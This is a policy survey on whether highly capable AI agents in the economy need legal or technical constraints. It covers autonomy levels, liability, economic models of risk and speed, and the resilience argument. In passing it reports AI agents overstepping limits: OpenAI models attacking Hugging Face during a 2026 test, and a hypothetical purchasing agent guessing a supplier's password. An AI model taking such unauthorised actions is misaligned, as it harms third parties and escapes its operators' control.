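# Constraints on highly capable AI in the economy: whether they are needed, and which ones

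## What it means to deploy AI with or without constraints

Constraints on AI in the economy are the legal rules and technical limits on what AI systems may do when they buy, sell, negotiate, write software or otherwise act for people and companies. Governments set some of these constraints, and the companies that build or use the systems set others. People who study the subject disagree about which constraints highly capable AI needs, and some think it needs none beyond the law that already applies to everyone.

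Most of the argument concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little step-by-step direction, using tools such as a web browser, program code or a payment account. A chatbot produces an answer and waits for the next prompt. In the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton say that people give an agent an end goal and some constraints, and the agent works out the means. A passenger in a driverless taxi, for example, names the destination and leaves every turn to the car. Nobody could run a taxi service if riders had to specify each turn, but riders give up control over the turns as a result. Chai and Railton argue that agency comes in degrees and is built from capacities such as planning and learning from feedback, so even a robot vacuum cleaner has a little of it.

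Deployment means using an AI system for real tasks, whether for the public, for customers or inside the company that built it. An agent involves a developer, which trains the underlying model, an operator, which runs the model in a product or business process, and a user, the person for whom the agent acts. One company can fill all these roles. The sharpest disputes are about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

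### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small café chain tells a purchasing agent to find 20,000 paper cups, delivered by the end of the month, for no more than $1,500.

The agent first opens a browser, reads suppliers' pages and draws up a shortlist. At this point the owner could restrict it to suppliers she has already vetted, or let it read pages but not fill in forms. Next it asks for quotes, which requires giving out facts about the business. She could limit which facts it may disclose, or require it to tell the supplier that no human is writing. This part of the job is old for the field. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* describes a video in which Anthropic's Claude model fills in and submits a fictional vendor-request form, using a feature released for testing in October 2024.

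The agent then negotiates the price, possibly with the supplier's own agent. The owner's $1,500 ceiling limits the bargaining, and a legislature could add other limits, such as a rule on what data a pricing program may use. Accepting an offer commits the chain to a contract, so this is the natural place for an approval step, in which the agent shows the terms and waits for a person to approve them. The agent also needs credentials to pay. The owner could type in the password herself, give the agent a card with a $1,500 cap, or give it unrestricted access to the company account. Afterwards, a log of the agent's actions lets her, the supplier or a court reconstruct what happened. An off-switch can be used at any point in the process.

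Other limits may have been in place before she typed the request. The developer may have trained the model to refuse certain tasks, and a government may have had a say in whether the developer could release it.

### Two senses of "unconstrained"

Unconstrained deployment means deployment under general law only, with no AI-specific rules and no technical limits beyond those the operator chooses. AI-specific rules and technical limits do not always occur together. A bank in a country without any AI statute may still impose strict spending caps on its agents and require human sign-off. A hobbyist in a country with a long AI statute may download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters the developer has published), remove its refusals and run it at home. So a person can oppose new AI legislation and still want agents to have spending caps or limited access to bank accounts.

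Operators have good reason to limit an agent when they would bear the loss themselves. The café owner, for example, does not want her agent to overpay. She has no such reason when the harm is an externality, meaning that it falls on people outside the transaction. Her agent might save her forty dollars by requesting quotes from four hundred suppliers, which would take up their time even though most never had a chance of getting the order. Whether voluntary limits are enough depends heavily on how much of the harm from AI agents falls on outsiders in this way.

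General law covers some of the gap. Contract law holds businesses to the bargains they authorise, tort law lets people sue those whose carelessness injured them, criminal law forbids fraud and computer intrusion whatever tool the culprit uses, and competition law bars rivals from agreeing on prices. These laws apply to a business that uses AI agents with or without an AI statute, so the dispute is about what to add to them.

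These rules leave room for additions because courts applying them often look for a person who intended something, was careless or agreed to something. When an AI agent chose the action, there may be no such person. Scientific American gave the example of an agent that signs a contract for an organisation and later breaks its terms, which raises the question of whether the organisation or the algorithm is responsible. The practical answer looks easy here, because only the organisation has a bank account. It looks harder when the agent does something that its developer, operator and user all failed to foresee, and each can blame the other two. Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, told the magazine that nobody had yet built the infrastructure to fit agents into the rules that keep markets in order.

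### Autonomy as a choice

An agent's autonomy is how far it acts without a person directing or approving its steps. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy does not simply rise with capability. In their account, a developer can build the same model, with the same tools and working environment, to run at any of five levels, each named after the role left to the user. They illustrate this with a request for research on the economic impact of generative AI, which the same model and tools handle at all five levels. The cup order could also be handled at each level.

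| Level | User's role | What the user can do | The cup order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs everything; the agent acts only on request | The owner looks for suppliers and asks the agent to summarise each quote |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the plan, divides the work, takes over at any moment | The agent collects quotes while the owner bargains |
| 3 | Consultant | Comments, asks for changes, pauses the agent, but may have no direct way to take over | The agent searches and bargains, and asks the owner what quality she wants |
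| 4 | Approver | Supplies credentials and signs off on consequential actions | The agent picks the supplier and the price; the owner approves the payment |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the log and can hit an emergency off-switch | The agent orders and pays; the owner takes delivery |

(The "operator" of level 1 is a person steering the agent, and has nothing to do with the business that runs a model in a product.)

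Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in practice depends on the agent's tools. A program that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has a browser, a code editor and a payment account but checks with its user before each step has low autonomy and high agency. Designers can limit either one. Taking away the company card lowers the purchasing agent's agency, while requiring a person to approve each payment lowers its autonomy.

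The claim that autonomy is a design decision is convincing. It rests on worked illustrations rather than an experiment, but these are enough to show that the same agent can run at different levels. It is less clear whether the lower levels give users real control. Feng and colleagues list two difficulties at level 4: users may rubber-stamp whatever appears on the screen, and an agent may fail to recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. They add that an agent that can earn revenue after a single click from its user is about as risky as one that needs no click. Their framework also leaves aside the commercial incentive to grant more autonomy. Owners use agents to save time, and each approval takes up some of that time. As an agent improves, each approval seems less worthwhile, so greater capability encourages owners to grant more autonomy, though it does not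 force them to.

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates so that others can rely on a developer's decision about how autonomous an agent should be. An outside body would test the agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may run with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate when any of these changed. Feng and colleagues suggest a test that starts with the agent working alone and adds human help until it succeeds. This is in slight tension with their main claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, because an agent that succeeds alone counts as level 5, and succeeding alone depends largely on capability.

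### What constraints act on, and which harms they address

Approval steps, spending caps, and rules that require agents to identify themselves or keep logs constrain what an agent does during a task. They can prevent harm without anyone having to prove afterwards who caused it.

Liability rules apply to the company rather than the agent, and determine who pays when something goes wrong. They take effect after the harm, although a company that expects to pay may tighten its agents' permissions beforehand. Rules on a model's release apply before there is any agent to supervise. They include tests before launch, licences, and nonproliferation, which means preventing harm by limiting who can obtain a capability. Timing matters most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall parameters that others have already copied. Measures that slow or pause the training of more capable models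 apply even earlier.

Which of these makes sense depends on the harm in view, and the trade in paper cups can supply an example of each main kind. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for a harmful purpose: a fraudster has an agent invent a cup supplier and send invoices to ten thousand cafés. An unauthorised action is something an agent does that its developer, operator or user did not permit. The purchasing agent, unable to get under $1,500, might guess the password to a wholesaler's members-only price list. (Something far more serious happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test.)

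Markets can fail even when nobody intends harm and every AI system follows its instructions. If every cup supplier lets a program set its prices, the programs may keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement between people, which economists call algorithmic collusion. Loss of human influence is harder to trace to any one transaction. The owner stops choosing suppliers, the suppliers stop setting prices, their banks stop reading loan applications, and after some years the people who nominally run these businesses may lack both the skill and the bargaining power to change how they run.

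People who disagree about constraints are often worried about different harms, and each constraint addresses only some of them. A spending cap on the café's agent does nothing about the fraudster, who runs a different agent without a cap. Restricting the release of frontier models might hamper him, but it would do little about collusion if fairly simple pricing programs can produce it. Liability deals quite well with the guessed password but hardly at all with the gradual loss of influence, because no court could identify a defendant.

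### How capable and how widely used

The usual measure for AI agents is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines it as the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. In January, METR (2026) estimated that this time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report by The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

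A 50% horizon means that the AI system fails half the time on tasks of that length. Fithian refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The tasks also favour work that a computer can check. METR's update added some that call for judgment, including designing new evaluations of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although they rated the newest models as borderline, while models from a year earlier fell clearly short.

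Success rates on real work are lower, but they are also rising. In *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success ranged from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice and that the gap is widening. He is probably right about the current level, but the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which weakens the case for postponing the question of constraints. Buying cups involves some work that is easy to check, such as whether the cups arrived at the agreed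 price, and some that takes judgment, such as whether the supplier is honest.

The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. An AI developer's use of its own product doesn't indicate how much the average firm uses AI, but it shows how heavily a company can rely on agents. Agents may also be speeding up their own improvement. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, and outside evaluators get only the access that company policy allows. Outsiders therefore cannot check the estimate, though it may well be sound.

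### Five positions and five questions

Advocates of few constraints would rely on general law and competition, and add rules only where a specific harm has appeared. Others would focus on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm whatever its source, rather than on restricting AI companies. A more interventionist camp wants direct limits on what AI agents may do, whoever built the model. Some want governments to have power over the most capable models, including a say in their release. A smaller group would give AI systems legal rights and duties, so that an agent could hold property and be liable for its debts.

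Much of the disagreement between them turns on matters of fact:

- Do AI agents stay within their instructions?
- What happens to prices and competition when agents do the buying and selling?
- Do liability and insurance make companies careful enough, even when a company is judgment-proof, that is, unable to pay for the harm it may cause?
- Do people keep their influence over the economy and the state when AI does most of the work?
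- Can one company or country hold to limits that its competitors do not share?

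## The case for few constraints

People who want few constraints on AI put the burden of proof on whoever proposes them. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argues that people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone first shows that serious harm is likely. He argues that lawsuits, existing statutes, competition and changing habits can deal with most problems as they appear, but he makes an exception for harm that is catastrophic, irreversible and imminent.

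The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this view to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He would let large companies and start-ups build AI as fast as they can, leave open-source developers alone, and have governments use AI to defend against misuse. President Trump expressed a similar view in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading companies to slow down. *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Trump wrote that the only control AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

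Advocates of few constraints make four arguments: delaying AI forgoes large benefits, existing law can punish harms once they appear, rules favour incumbents, and restraint would let China take the lead. These arguments support different amounts of freedom. For example, the argument about benefits counts against anything that slows useful AI, but the argument about incumbents counts only against rules that small companies cannot afford to follow.

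### What delay would cost

Trump has argued that AI and data centres could become a bigger economic engine than oil, gold, diamonds or the internet. He wrote "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" in a post quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a 'Hoax'*. Andreessen goes further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), claiming that slowing AI causes deaths that AI would have prevented.

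The victims of regulatory delay are hard to identify. If a regulator approves a drug that kills people, everyone knows whom to blame, but nobody can point to the patients who would have lived had a good drug arrived two years earlier. This gives officials a reason to be too cautious, and advocates of few constraints want a default that corrects for that bias.

Trump doesn't explain how AI would produce such large gains, but economists have described one way it could. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) starts from transaction costs, the costs of using a market, such as learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side complies. Much of this cost is people's working time, and AI agents could do the same work very cheaply.

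The café owner searching for paper cups might phone three suppliers and stop, because a fourth call probably wouldn't save her enough to justify the time. An agent can request dozens of quotes at once, read every review and watch prices for weeks. Shahidi and colleagues expect easier search to improve the purchases people already make and to lead people to attempt things that were previously too much trouble.

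People often settle a negotiation to be done with it. An AI agent is limited mainly by computing power, so it can start earlier, run many negotiations in parallel and hold out for longer. Shahidi and colleagues imagine agents that begin haggling over a summer rental a year and a half ahead. Contracting also gets cheaper if agents can verify who the other party is and monitor whether it delivers. Deals too small to justify a lawyer's or a manager's time might then become worth making.

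The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist largely because using the market is expensive. A café chain employs a bookkeeper because finding, hiring and checking a new one for each job would cost more than a salary. If AI agents make those steps cheap, the chain might buy bookkeeping by the hour. Shahidi and colleagues expect significant shifts in what firms do themselves and what they buy. It is less clear that firms would shrink, since agents could also make it cheaper to manage work inside a large company.

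AI agents could improve markets. Some companies profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't fit how much they call, and a competent agent would avoid those mistakes. Agents could also make some demanding market designs practical. Deferred acceptance, a procedure that Gale and Shapley published in 1962, matches people so that no two of them would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Participants have to rank their options, and a person can't rank thousands of jobs. An agent could produce the ranking from a paragraph about what its user wants.

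All of this is theory, and Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare open. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers by making search easier, but it largely did not. Sellers may make their prices harder to compare, and job seekers with agents may flood employers with applications. Some of the gains also depend on new rules. An agent cannot compare offers across shopping platforms that block it, so Shahidi and colleagues want regulators to require platforms to work with outside agents. The transaction-cost argument is strong against rules that slow each transaction, such as compulsory human approval of every purchase, but it gives little reason to oppose rules that help agents trade.

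### The gains so far

Researchers have measured some benefits of AI in individual tasks. Shahidi and colleagues cite a field experiment by Jabarian and Henkel in which job seekers did better after an interview with an AI system than after one with a human. They also cite work in which algorithmic help with writing job applications raised the chance of being hired.

Software is a harder test, because researchers can follow the work from the programmer to the customer. Demirer, Musolff and Yang did this in a study described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads.

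This is probably because writing code was only one of several bottlenecks. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and find people who want it. A 30% rise in releases is a substantial gain from a new technology, though it overstates the benefit if few people use the additional software. The economic cost of a year's delay has therefore probably been much smaller than the growth in coding suggests.

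That cost could rise quickly if other companies speed up as much as METR's researchers believe Anthropic has, or if they learn to remove the other bottlenecks. But most of the gap between code and useful products has little to do with AI legislation, so avoiding new AI rules would not close it.

### Punishing harm after it appears

Trump also argues that the government has all the power it needs. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he wrote on 14 September. He added that his administration had stopped people in AI from doing bad things, but Scribner notes that he did not elaborate. Two weeks later he named the Justice Department and the FBI as existing regulators, according to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*. On the same day he and a group of AI executives signed a voluntary accord on internal and external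 reviews. Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes him praising the companies for "tremendous self-policing".

Andreessen argues that most of the bad things people might do with AI are already crimes, so the authorities should enforce existing laws. For example, it is already a crime to invoice cafés for cups that don't exist.

The best reason for waiting to legislate is that legislators have to guess which products will exist and how they will fail. A court hears about an actual injury, with evidence of what the company knew and could have done. Detailed rules written for the chatbots of early 2023 would have been of little use for agents with payment accounts, and they might have blocked designs that turned out to be safe.

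Punishing companies after harm occurs works well when the harm is limited, a court can identify someone to hold responsible, and the threat of punishment makes companies careful enough. That last condition depends on the design of liability and insurance. This approach works badly when the first serious failure is irreversible. Thierer makes an exception for such cases, so his disagreement with advocates of regulation is partly about how likely and how near those harms are.

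Trump's version also differs from Thierer's because it relies on a strong president's discretion, whereas permissionless innovation relies on general laws that everyone can read in advance. The Trump administration has used that discretion. Scribner reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and stalled the release of its Mythos model. Companies can plan around a statute more easily than around a president's opinion of their chief executives, so people who want innovators to be free have reason to worry about this arrangement too.

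### Incumbents and China

Rules can protect established companies because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A $5 million safety audit would take 0.01% of a company's $50 billion revenue, but a start-up with $3 million in the bank couldn't afford it. Andreessen compares the politics to Prohibition, when Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban. He thinks some people who warn about AI are similarly sincere, while some heads of AI companies stand to profit from regulation.

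The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made the same accusation after Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying it smacked of "regulatory capture", the use of regulation by the companies it is meant to control. Sacks also suggested another selfish motive, that AI companies face massive product-liability claims if their models enable a damaging cyberattack. Trump implied nearly the opposite, that regulation would hurt the leading companies, when he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Strict rules could conceivably ruin some leading companies and entrench others, but Sacks and Trump offer no evidence about which effect would dominate.

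Regulatory capture is real, and it is a good reason to examine closely the rules that AI companies propose. But capture can also produce weak rules. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticises a draft bill from Anthropic as too lax because it would let the government block a model only over an imminent risk of at least $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to 50 people.

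Leaving AI unregulated would not necessarily keep the market open either. Shahidi and colleagues point out that a few large firms control the computing power, data and distribution that frontier models need. Legislators can reduce the burden on newcomers by exempting small developers or paying for audits with public money. The argument that rules protect incumbents is therefore mostly a reason to design them carefully, and it is much weaker against rules that apply only to the largest companies.

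The argument about China has had the most visible effect on policy. In May 2026 Trump called off an executive order on AI hours before he was due to sign it. According to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026), he worried that it could weaken America's lead. In September he wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the race would probably have no second place.

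This argument justifies leaving AI unconstrained only if a lead brings a lasting advantage and the constraints in question would shrink that lead. Trump asserts that the advantage would last but doesn't explain why. A lasting advantage is most plausible for military and cyber capabilities, where being a few months ahead could matter a great deal, and less plausible for ordinary commerce, since countries that adopted electricity late still benefited from it enormously.

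Constraints also differ in how much they would slow a leading country. A pause in training frontier models could reduce the United States' lead. Making the café's agent ask before it pays would have almost no effect on that lead, and rules that make models harder to steal would protect it. The argument therefore works much better against limits on development than against limits on what agents may do. Trump also said that China alone was happy about the opposition to AI in America, but China's Foreign Ministry publicly criticised the calls for a slowdown too. That criticism doesn't show what China would do if American companies slowed down, which depends on whether rivals can agree on limits and check compliance.

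### How much danger growth would be worth

Trump calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a hoax. Anyone who gives it even a small probability has to weigh that risk against the benefits of faster growth. The Stanford economist Charles Jones built a simple model of this tradeoff in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In the model, a society chooses how many years, T, to run a powerful AI system. Each year, consumption grows at a rate g, and everyone dies with probability d.

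Suppose first that utility, the economist's measure of wellbeing, is logarithmic, so that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. Society then picks the T that maximises

exp(−dT) × (u + gT)

The first part is the chance of surviving all T years. In the second part, u is the value of a year of life today, counted in years of consumption, and gT is what growth adds to it. Running the AI for one more year adds g but puts the whole value of life at risk, at an expected cost of d × (u + gT). Society should stop when the cost equals the gain, which gives

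T = 1/d − u/g

Jones sets annual growth at 10% and annual extinction risk at 1%. Americans value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year each, so u is about 6. T is then 100 − 60, or 40 years. Over that time, consumption grows 55-fold and the risk of extinction is 1 − exp(−0.4), or about one third. Jones's own results match these figures.

This argument for speed is fragile because it depends on the assumed risk. At a yearly risk of 2%, the formula gives 50 − 60, which is negative, so society should never start. That is the result for any risk above g/u, about 1.7% a year, and Jones says that his risk figures are completely made up. The expected gain is also modest. Society would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a two-thirds chance of a life worth 10, which has an expected value of 6.7, about 12% more than the certain 6 it has today.

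The answer also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for more sharply curved functions. When γ is 2, utility in Jones's model is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today. Utility is therefore 6 now and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Society still uses the AI at a yearly risk of 1%, but for only 4.5 years, almost 90% less time than with logarithmic utility. Over that period, consumption rises by 57% and the total risk is 4%.

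The prospect of longer lives restores the willingness to take risks. Jones shows this in a second model, where society faces the whole extinction risk once, when it adopts the AI. Adoption raises growth from 2% to 10%. With γ at 2, society adopts the AI if the risk is below 4.9%. If the AI also halves the yearly death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, that cutoff rises to 29%.

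| γ | First model: years of AI use at 1% yearly risk | First model: total risk accepted | Second model: one-time risk accepted, lives of 100 years | Second model: one-time risk accepted, lives of 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the second model) | 40 | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The jump comes from how Jones discounts future wellbeing, at 1% a year plus the death rate. When the death rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, the total falls from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. That alone would justify a 25% risk (1 − 1.5/2). People get less out of each additional dollar, but in this model additional years of life don't lose value in the same way.

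Jones gives advocates of speed their best argument, which is more about medicine than wealth. It holds only if AI delivers very large medical gains and society could not get them more safely by waiting. Jones leaves out safety research and notes that delay may be best while the risk can still fall. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, but many people think extinction is worse.

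Even the version of the model most favorable to deployment is a weak argument for leaving it unconstrained. In that version, society stops deployment after 40 years because life is by then too good to risk. Somebody would need the power to stop every company at that point, including those that could still profit by continuing.

### The value of waiting

In Jones's models the size of the danger is known, and nobody learns more about it by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study what happens when society can learn. In their model, each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, the damage grows with its capability, and some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is schools, which might be unable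 to get rid of language models even after learning that the models harm students.

As long as no disaster happens, people become more confident that none will. Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability that the technology is dangerous and assume that, if it is, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is dangerous falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster. A sector should adopt the technology when the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster now, times the chance of being unable to switch back, times the value that would be lost. The least dangerous sectors therefore adopt it first, and the others follow as confidence grows.

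In one numerical example, the old technology grows at 2% a year, half of the sectors that adopt the new one get stuck with it, and a disaster does damage worth one to five times a sector's output. The best path to full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because a more capable technology does more damage. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of it.

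Private firms would move faster than this, because they count only the damage they expect to bear themselves. They may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. A social media platform might profit from AI-generated disinformation that does great damage to democracy, so one of the most harmful uses could be among the first. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct both problems by taxing each sector's use of the technology by the amount of expected harm that firms ignore. A uniform tax would slow everyone down but leave the order unchanged. A regulator could instead let low-risk sectors, presumably including the buying of paper cups, choose freely and make high-risk sectors wait.

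The long delays depend on several assumptions that Thierer or Andreessen could reasonably reject. The model assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so little is lost by waiting at first. Under the paper's adoption rule, a technology that started more than 25% better would enter the safest sectors immediately. The damage from a disaster also has to be at least as large as the technology's output. When it is smaller, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth calls for faster adoption. The model also has no rival country, so nobody loses a lead by waiting.

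The disagreement with Thierer depends most on how society learns about the danger. In the model, society learns as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Thierer thinks people learn mainly by trying things. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might teach society about misuse or safe use, and that this could justify experiments in a few sectors. AI agents probably fit Thierer's view better, since many of their failures appear only when they deal with real websites, customers and other agents. But trying agents in a few places first would reveal many of those failures while leaving most of the economy able to turn back.

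The finding that firms adopt too fast is more robust than the forty- and sixty-year figures. It requires only that firms might be unable to stop using the technology after a disaster, and that they expect others to bear part of the damage. If firms in the model were liable for all the damage, they would adopt the technology at the same pace as a government that counted every loss.

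## The case for strengthening society instead of restricting AI makers

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather prepare hospitals, power companies and governments to withstand the harm from a dangerous technology than slow its adoption, as Acemoglu and Lensman would. They set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and defended it in a second essay for the institute in May 2026.

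"AI as Normal Technology" calls AI "normal" because it expects AI to change society as electricity and the internet did, profoundly but gradually. The paper accepts more regulation than Andreessen does, including safety rules where market pressure falls short and transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems. It opposes nonproliferation, arguing that it would be hard to enforce and would leave society badly exposed if it failed.

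### Why the economy changes slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations eventually rearrange their work around them. The first stage can move very fast without speeding up the others. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

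AI adoption is even slower where mistakes are harmful. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in the tests the tool was partly repeating the doctor's diagnosis.

The economic record up to spring 2026 fits this account. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) noted that American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5% three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. The finding that AI greatly increased coding but barely changed what software people downloaded is also consistent with it.

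The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, objects in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, when the boldest will set the pace of adoption. It cites an early study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. This is compatible with slow economic change, since a doctor can ask a chatbot to check a treatment plan without reorganising the hospital. But it weakens the claim that institutions will keep unproven AI away from important decisions, because the doctors mostly didn't wait for their institutions to decide.

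### Attackers don't have to wait

Slow adoption doesn't protect against the fraudster who bills cafés for cups that don't exist, because he needs no committee's approval and has no staff to retrain. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this, so they base their argument about misuse on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. In a guide for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say that a reader can accept their economic argument and reject their safety argument without contradiction.

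Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, because a model often has too little information to identify them. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may be marketing a product or trying to steal passwords. A criminal's own software combines the email with personal details from social media and a way to exploit stolen logins, but the model receives only the request for the email. They would therefore rely mostly on defences where attacks arrive, such as email filters, browser warnings and staff training.

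Their main evidence that defenders can benefit from powerful tools is the history of automated bug-finding. Programs called fuzzers feed software unusual inputs until something breaks, and they have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Although anyone can download fuzzers, they have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test.

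But after a flaw is found, defenders still have to install the repair, and a small hospital may take months to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption therefore counts against their optimism about defence, because the hospital will be slow to adopt new protections while an attacker can use a new model the day it comes out. They concede that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies face real risk, and that earlier transitions were rough, with 15-year-olds bringing down leading shopping sites. Defenders will probably gain the advantage at large software companies well before they do at rural clinics.

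Biology differs from cybersecurity because attackers face delays too. Making a weapon requires acquiring materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that people rarely write down, and defenders can intervene at each of these steps. These obstacles give governments more time, although a single failure could do much more damage.

### Three marks of an extraordinary intervention

Thompson accepts the economic argument but is much more worried about risk. He thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it develops dangerous capabilities that even its developers did not expect. Narayanan and Kapoor report in their 2026 essay that he wrote he could understand treating AI as abnormal and using "extraordinary regulations" to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Since he also concluded that AI is abnormal, they infer that he supports such regulations, though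 he leaves the details vague.

They reply by defining an extraordinary intervention. First, it is precautionary, so it restricts people because of predicted harm rather than harm that has occurred. Second, it burdens people who are not responsible for the harm. A ban on releasing a model, for example, falls on the developer and its honest customers as well as on criminals. Third, it bypasses normal lawmaking, perhaps through an emergency declaration or executive order.

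Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification should be. They consider export controls on chips a modest intervention and voluntary testing before release a fairly mild one, but they strongly oppose a licensing system in which officials decide which models the public may have.

The third mark is a good reason to distrust rule by presidential order, but not a reason to oppose a licensing law that Congress debates and passes. The second mark applies better to misuse than to unauthorised actions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models that attacked Hugging Face in July were undergoing the company's own cybersecurity tests. A rule about such tests would therefore burden the company responsible.

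### Relying on a single chokepoint

Nuclear nonproliferation depends on controlling enriched uranium, which is difficult to produce and hard to build a bomb without. Even so, enforcement has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no equivalent material to control, because researchers already know the main techniques, training keeps getting cheaper, and competitors can soon match the leading models.

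Governments that wanted to keep a capability scarce would therefore need more and more power. They might first license the largest models, then prohibit open-weight releases, then restrict who may use models over the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of such restrictions to say in advance where they would stop. They point out that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it should always be able to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Court rulings and executive action later reversed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

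Nonproliferation could also fail all at once. If someone leaks a model's parameters, or a technical breakthrough makes similar models cheap to train, the capability becomes widely available and a country that relied on scarcity has no other defence. Restrictions can make the damage worse by concentrating the market, since a flaw in one model would then expose every product built on it. They can also deprive defenders of good tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's frontier models against its attackers and had to use Chinese ones.

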